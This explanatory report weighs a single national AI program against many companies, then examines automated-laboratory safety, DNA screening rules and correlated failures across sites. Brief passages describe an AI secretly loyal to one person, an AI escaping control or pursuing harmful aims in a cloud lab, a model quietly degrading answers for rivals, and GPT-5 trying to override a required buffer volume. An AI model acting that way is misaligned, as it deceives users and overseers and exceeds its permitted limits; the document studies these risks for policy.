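Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race. They argue that a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself, just as a badly run nuclear power station does the most damage nearby, and that there was never an arms race in nuclear power. They explicitly exclude military AI from this argument, which is a large omission for a comparison with Genesis because the Department of Energy also maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

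### Concentrated power

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government than any of several companies could be.

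One fear is that someone could train an AI system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone, a problem called "secret loyalties". A competitor might notice this, but under a single project very few outsiders would know how to look for it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough.

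Defenders of a single project can reply that good rules would limit its power. The government could ban it from lobbying or buying media companies, publish its risk analyses, and let many businesses adapt and sell its models. Forethought likes these ideas but doubts they would last. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly would share its models only while the rules required it to, and it might be powerful enough to get those rules changed.

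The usual alternative to a single program is a handful of companies, whose power is already a concern. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. Merging five such companies would make this problem worse, though it would remain even if they stayed separate.

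### Information security

The sides disagree most directly about theft. Stolen weights, like downloaded ones, are beyond the developer's control.

A single project would probably have better protection than any one company, including help from the government's own security experts. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and harder. With several projects, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security.

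Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10 percent chance of having its model's weights stolen this year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A single project would then be safer even if its fame tripled its risk to 30 percent, and would be worse only if its risk were more than four times that of one company.

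The calculation changes if the government requires strong security everywhere. If each of the five companies' risk fell to 2 percent, their combined risk would be just under 10 percent, and the single project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that. Forethought expects the US government to be able and willing to secure several projects, but acknowledges it could be wrong about this. Its critics doubt that all five companies would ever meet the standard, and the more people know how a system works, the more of them can leak or sell the information.

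How well a single project could protect its model weights also depends on who is trying to steal them. Better security would stop many criminal groups, but China has the resources to keep trying, and merging the projects would give it more reason to. Forethought therefore thinks centralizing is more likely to keep dangerous models from small groups than from China.

A science program might have the security weaknesses of both arrangements. A shared national platform is an attractive target, and the Genesis projects involve hundreds of institutions, each with its own staff, passwords and visitors. The program also mostly uses commercial models, and the suppliers hold the weights, so even perfect security at the national laboratories would not protect them.

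Any benefit from security may be brief. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, so governments that wanted to hold back capabilities for more than a few months would have to restrict downloadable models and perhaps even ordinary paid access.

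A single project might keep its lead for longer if it sold no access to its models, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a public one. But this would also deprive everyone else of the benefits and worsen the concentration of power.

### How the premises look in late 2026

The claim that adoption is slow has held up fairly well for the economy as a whole. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is affecting jobs slowly, though he disagrees with them about its dangers. In May, US economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 percent. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

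Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the pace of invention matters little because harm comes from use, and use spreads slowly. That argument has held up much less well inside the AI companies, because a company that uses its own model to do AI research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can also skip the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology.

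Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about limited capability has held up less well. In 2025 they wrote that AI seemed to have only a modest effect on real software engineering, which is no longer true. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This makes the prediction about persuasion look much less likely to hold, but does not quite refute it, because people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such tests reveal little about persuading someone to do something dangerous.

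Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't prove a discontinuity, but it means that one could occur within a few years. A policy that works only without a discontinuity therefore needs a plan for what to do if one occurs.

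The case for one program also rests on the weak premise that a government could keep the most capable AI in one place. China already has the best downloadable model, so a single Western project would not be the only one. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet write from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory whose staff have good reason to value secrecy. They want a much larger government effort to explore the threats AI could create, but conclude that preventing access to what AI can offer "seems impossible at the moment".

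Resilience also depends on governments, which have done little so far. Generous and colleagues describe a long reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Kapoor and Narayanan say much the same about the US government, and suggest that restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. Protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes money and cooperation from many agencies, which are hard to secure in a few months.

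### What each side would have to show

Each side's remedy can make the disaster the other side fears more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognize. Open models help defenders and limit monopolies, but releasing them would be a serious mistake if AI became able to escape human control. Restricting access to models might contain such an AI, but would give a few people enormous power if it never appeared. The table lists evidence that could change a reasonable person's mind on each point.

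| Point in dispute | Supporters of one program would have to show | Supporters of many programs would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The project withstands determined attacks by a foreign state | The least secure developer withstands them too |
| Racing | China does not speed up in response, and the project delays models that fail safety tests | Regulators can delay a model without a less careful competitor gaining from it |
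| Power | An outside body can overrule the project and has actually done so | No single developer gets far enough ahead to dominate the others |
| Time | The project's lead lasts long enough to make the next model safe | Hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers finish their defenses before downloadable models catch up |

Neither side has shown most of these things. For a single program, the hardest seems to be the test of power, because nobody can run it until the project is already powerful. For many independent programs, the hardest is probably time, because the defenses are years behind while the models are only months behind.

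Forethought thinks that how well either approach is run matters more than which one is chosen. It also suggests arrangements between the two. In one, a central project would be limited to pretraining and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In another, many companies could keep building AI but would need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model.

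Automated science could divide the work in a similar way. A government could limit experiments on dangerous pathogens to a few well-guarded laboratories and still let outside scientists check the less sensitive results. There is little reason to restrict either experiments on lithium compounds or the checking of their results.

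## Accidents and misuse in automated laboratories

How closely people need to guard an automated laboratory depends largely on whether a failure there can spread. Fires, toxic fumes and broken instruments harm the people and equipment nearby. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, point out that these laboratories usually handle small quantities of chemicals, which limits most accidents. Small quantities give little protection against a dangerous microbe, because it can reproduce. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection.

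Most automated laboratories described in published papers work in chemistry and materials science, so most of the evidence is about local accidents. The worst possible outcomes, from both accidents and misuse, are in biology, where there is much less evidence.

### One experiment through a closed loop

In a closed loop, software proposes an experiment and writes a protocol, a list of exact instructions. Machines carry out the protocol, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. Each of these five steps has its own typical mistakes and safeguards. One common safeguard is an interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action, such as a switch that keeps a furnace from heating while its door is open.

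| Step | A possible mistake | Safeguards that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent suggests two chemicals that react violently together | A list of forbidden combinations; a chemist's approval |
| Protocol | A unit error turns 5 microliters into 5 milliliters | Software limits on every amount |
| Execution | A robot arm swings into a closed glass door | A rule check before each movement; an interlock |
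| Measurement | The software mistakes a known compound for a new one | Control samples; a second kind of measurement |
| Next choice | The agent trusts a wrong result and raises the temperature | A fixed maximum temperature; a person's approval of each batch |

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a six-month project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 drove an automated lab in search of a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients, and there are far too many possible recipes to try them all.

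GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a tray of 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times, with control samples in other wells. Validation software rejected any design that broke its rules on layout, ingredients or volumes. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, so GPT-5 could choose the ingredients but not how a robot arm moved. The machines incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, then measured how much of a glowing green protein each well had produced and returned the results to GPT-5.

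OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes six rounds that tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, and a Ginkgo Bioworks press release also reports more than 36,000 experiments. Smith and colleagues' paper lists 480 plates and 29,527 recipes for GPT-5's six rounds, so the larger numbers appear to cover the whole project. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that AI was not responsible for all of the gains. The researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract at about the same time as they gave GPT-5 internet access and the earlier team's paper, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed.

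Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws that the researchers discovered only after the machines had run the plates. On one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required amount of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, so the reactions exceeded their 20-microliter limit. The researchers changed the validation software to block this. On the other, GPT-5's code converted nanoliters to microliters incorrectly, so the wells contained only two sugars. This mistake probably became possible only when the researchers gave GPT-5 a computer in the fourth round.

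The flawed plates make up 0.4 percent of those that ran. That figure leaves out the designs that the validation software had already rejected, so it is not GPT-5's overall error rate. Because the software would reject some designs, the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Neither mistake was dangerous with these ingredients. The conversion error made the amounts 1,000 times too small, but an error that made them 1,000 times too large could cause a fire or explosion if the chemicals gave off heat as they reacted.

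### Valid plans that are dangerous

Ginkgo's validation software mainly checked whether the machines could carry out a plan, but a plan they can carry out may still be unsafe. For example, a correctly formatted protocol can combine two chemicals that release a toxic gas. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for controlling automated laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models notice laboratory hazards. The researchers photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with a robot's cameras, and devised 164 tasks of varying risk. For each task, a model had to identify the hazards, explain what could go wrong and write a safe plan. In the most dangerous cases, the right answer was to refuse.

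People with relevant training scored 87.3 out of 100. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7, although it answered 76.4 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in about a third of the riskier tasks, compared with 5.5 percent for the people. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores, but Claude scored almost ten points higher on the open tasks. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is common in chemistry laboratories.

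Newer models have replaced all of these and may do better. The score also mixes several measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the one people wrote, so 53.7 does not mean that almost half the plans would cause an accident. No robot carried out any of the plans. The results are still a good reason not to give a model control of equipment just because it has passed a multiple-choice safety exam.

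Tobias and Wahab want a person who understands the experiment to approve every plan and all the code, and the system to prevent changes afterward. This is practical for a few long experiments, but in the Ginkgo project, a chemist who spent one minute on each recipe would have needed about 12 working weeks to read them all. A person could much more quickly approve the list of ingredients and the maximum amounts, and let software enforce them.

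### Stopping a command before a machine carries it out

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software built to catch programming errors at the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Researchers there write short programs to control the robot arm and other equipment, and a missing line can cause expensive damage. A glass door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

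RABIT intercepts each command and checks it against 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. One general rule is that an arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed. If a command breaks a rule, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. After each permitted command, it compares the devices' reported state with the expected state and stops the experiment if they differ.

To test RABIT, the researchers used a mock-up with cheaper robot arms and cardboard or toy devices. A colleague, acting as an inexperienced programmer, made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the programs. RABIT caught eight of them. After the researchers improved it, it caught 12, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment. A simulator caught one more, for a total of 13, or 81 percent, with no false alarms.

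The 81 percent detection rate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers improved RABIT after seeing these 16 mistakes and then tested it on the same ones. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating it as the rate in a real laboratory. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, though, since false alarms were part of the reason another laboratory at the university had stopped using safety sensors.

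RABIT missed some mistakes because it depends on what the devices can report. In one test, the program left out the command to pick up a vial, and the arm performed the rest of the experiment without one. The gripper had no sensor to detect that the vial was missing. In another test, the arm stayed within its limits, but the vial it was holding hit the platform. The researchers then corrected the software. RABIT also does not account for people nearby. Stopping an arm is not always safe, since it may be left holding a volatile chemical where someone could bump into it.

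RABIT can only allow a command or stop the experiment. *Safe-SDL* proposes a controller that can also correct a command, using a control barrier function. The function h measures how far the laboratory is from a safety limit, so h is positive in safe conditions and zero at the limit. The controller lets this margin shrink only in proportion to what remains of it:

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

Here x is the state of the laboratory, such as its temperatures and the positions of its robots, ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. Suppose a hotplate must stay below 150°C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 100°C the margin is 50 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 5 degrees a minute. At 140°C it may rise by 1 degree a minute, and at 150°C it may not rise at all. If the agent's command is too aggressive, the controller substitutes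 the closest permitted one:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{AI}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

In this formula, u_AI is the agent's command and u* is the one the machine carries out. The advantage is that the agent's reasoning does not have to be correct. But *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the method works only if the controller can influence the danger. Once a reaction starts generating its own heat, turning off the hotplate may not be enough. The formula also cannot account for a mislabeled bottle, because x does not include the bottle's true contents.

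*Safe-SDL* proposes treating each physical step like a database transaction. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the step, checks the limits, carries out the step and confirms the result. If something fails, the software cancels the transaction and tries to restore the earlier state. This works well for a reserved instrument, but not for chemicals that have already been mixed.

Osprey, the software behind the AI agent at the Advanced Light Source, relies on simpler safeguards: fixed limits and an operator's approval. The approval is important because a setting within the limits can still be wrong. *Safe-SDL* says Osprey addresses human oversight but lacks a single theory covering permitted conditions, real-time control and execution. Fixed limits are also easier to choose for a magnet than for a new chemical mixture, which can be dangerous even if every ingredient is within its own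 limit.

### Watching the room

Some accidents happen even when the commands are correct. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the distance and force sensors on a mobile robot do not detect small hazards such as a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill. According to *LabRobFail* (2026), even a slightly misaligned pipette can contaminate a sample and invalidate a long series of later steps.

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system for a University of Liverpool laboratory with three mobile robots. The system looks for people without lab coats, people lying on the floor, and overheating equipment. An AI model that interprets images then suggests where the robots should go, to keep them and their flammable batteries away from a fire or an injured person.

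Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report that the system spotted 88 percent of possible hazards and made the right decision about the robots 95 percent of the time. For safety reasons, they replayed recordings from the laboratory through the software and simulated the accidents instead of starting fires or staging emergencies near the robots.

Much of the 95 percent success rate also seems to come from ordinary software that removed unsafe positions from the list before the model chose one for each robot. With this filter, one model succeeded in 19 of 20 simulated worker accidents, but another succeeded in only eight. In simulated fires, one model's success rate fell to one in ten when the list included every position.

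Chemist Eye's models were also slow, taking 12 to 18 seconds to analyze images with several people. A solvent fire can spread in less time, and Munguia-Galeano and colleagues concede that the robots would probably not reach safety before it did. Chemist Eye could supplement smoke detectors, sprinklers and interlocks, but not replace them.

### The A-Lab's doubtful discoveries

None of these safeguards would have helped the A-Lab in 2023, because nothing went physically wrong in the laboratory. The A-Lab was meant to make solid compounds that computer calculations had predicted. Tobias and Wahab describe how its software used published research to propose up to five recipes for each target compound. Other software identified each product from its X-ray pattern, and a learning algorithm looked for better recipes.

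The A-Lab's researchers reported success with more than 70 percent of the targets. In 2024, chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reexamined the published data and argued that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They doubted the automated reading of the X-ray patterns and objected that the predictions assumed each element had its own positions in the crystal. In real samples, similar elements often share positions at random, and many of these disordered compounds were already known. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so software may identify a known disordered compound as the predicted one.

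The researchers later rechecked the reported successes by hand and confirmed most of them. The laboratory therefore still has a good record of making compounds, but its claim to have discovered them is much weaker.

More experiments of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The software looked for the ordered compounds that the calculations had predicted, and no step in the loop checked whether a disordered version was already known. Repeated samples can reveal random variation. In the Ginkgo project, for example, GPT-5 flagged variation of more than 40 percent between identical reactions, and the researchers reduced the typical variation to 17 percent by changing some of the solutions. But four copies of an A-Lab sample would have had the same pattern and received the same wrong label. Finding the error took another kind of measurement, or a chemist who doubted the assumption.

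*Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* describes the more general danger. Models often perform poorly on unfamiliar chemicals, and an agent that trusts their predictions too much makes worse choices at each later step, which may waste hours of robot time or create hazardous conditions. One remedy is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but that would not have helped the A-Lab if all of the models had assumed ordered crystals.

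Errors in the scientific record can also spread, even when the experiment is harmless. Tobias and Wahab's 2025 review was published after the criticism of the A-Lab, but it gives the lab's success rate as 71 to 74 percent and does not mention the dispute.

### Few accidents on the public record

The published safety studies describe few real accidents in automated laboratories. Wattoo and colleagues mention broken doors and some collisions between a robot arm and nearby equipment. Jams and spills at the A-Lab were also minor. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures, and argues that safety must come first as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. It compares their development with that of self-driving cars. However, a laboratory can leave a broken instrument unreported, whereas a car crash on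 a public road has witnesses and usually a police report.

*A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* notes that no authoritative database covers accidents and near misses in ordinary laboratories. The incomplete figures it cites include more than 260 accidents in US chemical laboratories since 2001, most of which caused casualties. It also describes an explosion in Beijing in 2018 that killed three students. Given such large gaps in the records, a lack of accident reports from the much smaller number of automated laboratories is weak evidence that they are safe.

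The absence of reported accidents would be weak evidence of safety even if every laboratory reported everything. Suppose 50 automated laboratories each operated for 200 days in a year without a serious accident, for a total of 10,000 days. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about three accidents per 10,000 days, or one every 17 years in each laboratory and three a year across all 50.

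Automated laboratories may still be safer than ordinary ones. Tobias and Wahab expect automation to reduce accidents caused by tiredness and inattention, and people outside the room are not exposed to the fumes inside it. To find out, researchers would need records of operating hours, accidents and near misses from both kinds of laboratory doing similar work.

### How remote laboratories could help people who mean harm

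A person who wants to misuse dual-use research needs information, but also equipment, materials and practical skill, which are hard to get. Many people who understand an experiment on paper cannot make it work. A cloud laboratory supplies the equipment and much of the skill. This greatly helps a scientist at a small college, but it could also help someone who means harm.

Cost and programming still keep many people from using cloud laboratories. Tobias and Wahab estimate that a subscription costs around $50,000 a month or more, and customers have to submit their experiments as code. AI agents could remove the need to program. Coscientist, a system from Carnegie Mellon University based partly on GPT-4, planned chemistry experiments and wrote the code for Emerald Cloud Lab, a large commercial operator. Its developers warned that it made malicious experiments much easier for people without training.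 They also considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than machines that are merely controlled remotely, because its operator can screen the work.

OpenAI likewise says that GPT-5's ability to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate biological harm.

The operator of an automated laboratory can verify a customer's identity and employer, check that the requested work fits the customer's stated purpose, and keep records for investigators. Screening orders without checking customers would be laborious. Suppose one order in 100,000 is malicious, and the screening catches it but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. If they already know the customers, they can clear many of these orders quickly.

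### DNA screening and Executive Order 14292

Companies that make DNA to order verify who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with potentially dangerous ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how US screening went from a voluntary industry practice to a matter of government policy.

In April 2024, the White House science office issued a framework for researchers with federal life-science funding. It restricted which suppliers they could use for synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). On 5 May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the office that, more than 400 days after the order, it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

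The United States issued its replacement rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting by the journal *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from government-approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending around October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must implement much of this without enough new money.

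Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but saw several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse, but objects that it covers only federally funded researchers and sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that it applies only in the United States and only to newly made synthesizers, though it encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

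Only Congress can extend the DNA screening requirements beyond federal grantees. The text of such a law already exists, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Hopkins expects US rules to have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

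Executive Order 14292 also called for new rules on dual-use research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that a 2024 policy had combined the review of such research with the review of pathogens modified in ways that could make a pandemic more likely. The policy was due to take effect the day after the order was issued, but the order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace it. DNA screening is not a substitute for this kind of review, because an AI agent could propose a dangerous experiment with material already in the laboratory's freezer, which would involve no DNA order to screen.

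### National facilities and commercial cloud laboratories

A national facility has clear advantages over a cloud laboratory in preventing misuse. The Genesis order calls for strict vetting of users, and federally funded researchers must follow the November policy on DNA. A cloud laboratory may have privately funded customers whose DNA purchases the policy does not cover. These customers may also keep the purpose of their work secret for commercial reasons, which makes a suspicious order harder to recognize.

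Commercial operators still have good reason to be careful, since a single serious incident could ruin the company. There are also few of them, so if Congress required every operator to vet its customers, inspectors would not have many companies to visit. Strateos, one of the best-known cloud laboratories, has ended its public service and now builds private laboratories for clients.

Vetting does much less to prevent accidents than to prevent misuse. The A-Lab's researchers were the kind of people a national program would approve, and they still published a mistake in *Nature*. Distance is a bigger problem for cloud laboratories, because the scientist who understands the experiment is somewhere else and the staff on site may not realize that anything is wrong. Tobias and Wahab give the example of faulty AI-generated code that leads to mislabeled materials and a noxious reaction. A national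 facility has the same problem if its users work remotely, although the graduate students who look after the A-Lab from home at least know both the robots and the experiments.

Tobias and Wahab also imagine a cloud laboratory that runs every customer's experiments through its own central AI system. If someone took control of that system, or if it began to pursue harmful aims of its own, it could rewrite many experiments at once. A national platform with one shared agent would be just as vulnerable, even if it had vetted its users carefully.

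Safety precautions should therefore depend more on the materials a laboratory handles than on who owns it. For lithium compounds or cell-free proteins, a commercial laboratory with interlocks, fixed limits and known customers is probably safe enough. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens also needs sealed rooms and a biologist who approves each change to the experiment, even if that means stopping the robots overnight.

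## How soon failures appear and how many sites fail together

Automated laboratories have few accidents on record partly because they have not yet run many experiments. People can use a popular chatbot more times in a minute than they use a laboratory in a year, so a fault that would appear almost at once in the chatbot may never appear in the laboratory. The number of sites that share a fault also matters, because a hundred failures in one week can do far more damage than one a year for a century. The two examples below use invented failure rates.

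### A fault that occurs once in a million uses

Suppose an AI model has a fault that occurs at random, once in a million uses. If p is the chance of the fault in a single use, the chance of getting through n uses without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In a service with a billion uses a day, this fault will occur about 1,000 times a day, and the first failure will come after a minute and a half on average. That scale is realistic, since BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports a similar number of users for a single developer.

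For a program of 36,000 experiments, about as many as GPT-5 and Ginkgo ran in six months, the formula gives 1 − 0.999999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 percent. At that pace, a laboratory would need about 14 years to run a million experiments.

Each use is equally risky in both places. The service has many more failures, but its developer can learn about the fault on the first day, while the laboratory will probably never see it. If the fault only spoils a recipe, the laboratory is better off. If it causes an explosion, 3.5 percent is a high risk for one project, and the staff will have had no warning from an earlier failure.

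Now suppose the program finishes without a single failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 36,000 trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 12,000. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 83,000 times a day in a service used a billion times a day. A clean laboratory record is therefore a poor reason to release the same model to the public. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take three million trials without a failure.

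Even a failure rate of one in 12,000 may be too optimistic, because it counts every experiment as a separate trial. GPT-5's two known design mistakes each affected a whole plate, and the 36,000 recipes were on only 580 plates. If none of the 580 plates had such a mistake, that would only show that the rate was below about one plate in 190.

### Looking for rare faults before release

Before release, a model is typically tested on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out this gap and presents a way to use a small test to estimate the risk of rare failures at the larger scale.

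Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A request for a dangerous recipe might get a refusal 9,999 times and a useful answer once. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability of a bad answer to each query, even if the model had not yet given one. If that probability is pᵢ for query i, the chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

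$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of the risk comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to get a bad answer. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p for the worst query by roughly the same factor, where p is its chance of getting a bad answer. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p (in base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and should fall to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then get a bad answer about once in 60 tries.

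"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to certify that a model is safe. A laboratory could try something similar by having its AI agent write thousands of protocols that no robot carries out. This would catch some dangerous instructions, but not equipment faults such as a sticking valve.

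Developers would also like to produce examples of a rare behavior on demand so they can study it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling answers until the behavior appears, then training the model on those examples. For a one-in-a-million fault, finding each example would take about a million samples on average.

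### One hundred sites and one shared flaw

In the second example, each of 100 sites has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k}\approx 7.6\times10^{-8}$$

which is below one in ten million. If instead every failure comes from one shared flaw that brings down all 100 sites at once, the chance is 1 percent. The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would miss the difference.

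Whether sites fail independently or together matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If one hospital closes, its patients can go to the next town, but they can't if ten neighboring hospitals close together. Suppose each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of failing, and harm equals the square of the number that fail. The expected harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its average. If the sites fail independently, this is 0.99 + 1, or about 2. If a shared flaw means that either all of them fail or none do, it is 0.01 × 100², or 100.

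Real sites fall somewhere between these extremes. Nuclear engineers have long studied common-cause failures, and the NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, describes several ways to model them. The simplest divides a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part and a shared part:

$$Q=(1-\beta)\,Q+\beta\,Q$$

In the model, β is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, and any such cause is assumed to disable the whole group. The table applies the model to the 100 sites.

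| | No shared causes | One failure in ten has a shared cause | All failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | Below 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number | 2 | 12 | 100 |

Even when nine in ten failures are purely local, the expected harm is six times what it would be if the sites failed independently. Most of that harm comes from an event that happens once in a thousand years on average, so the sites' records probably wouldn't include one.

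Buying from different suppliers does not always remove a shared cause of failure. The NRC cautions that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and that different designs can still share maintenance and surroundings. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had both electric and steam-driven emergency pumps so that one problem would not stop both kinds. In 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both.

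### How many sites share a model

Neither wide deployment nor a central program is inherently less likely to make many sites fail together. A national platform may run one model in all its laboratories, as Genesis would if its plans to share models and robot skills succeed, and thousands of firms may buy from one developer. 문 (2026) reports in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that OpenAI has more than 2 million business customers, far more than the number of national laboratories in any country. A program director could order half the laboratories to use another developer's model. No one has that authority over all those firms, though competition may still divide them among developers.

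Using several models reduces shared failures less than it would if the models made errors independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests likely reasons, including similar designs, training methods and training data.

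*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. For example, if each program failed 10 percent of the time, a majority of five independent programs would fail 0.9 percent of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the failure rate would be above 5 percent.

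Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this in trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that simply followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was partly correlated between models. If ρ is the average correlation, σ² the variance of one model's remaining behavior and N the number of models, the variance of their average is

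$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In this experiment, the variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010, however many models a bank consulted. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. With just seven models, this evidence is only suggestive.

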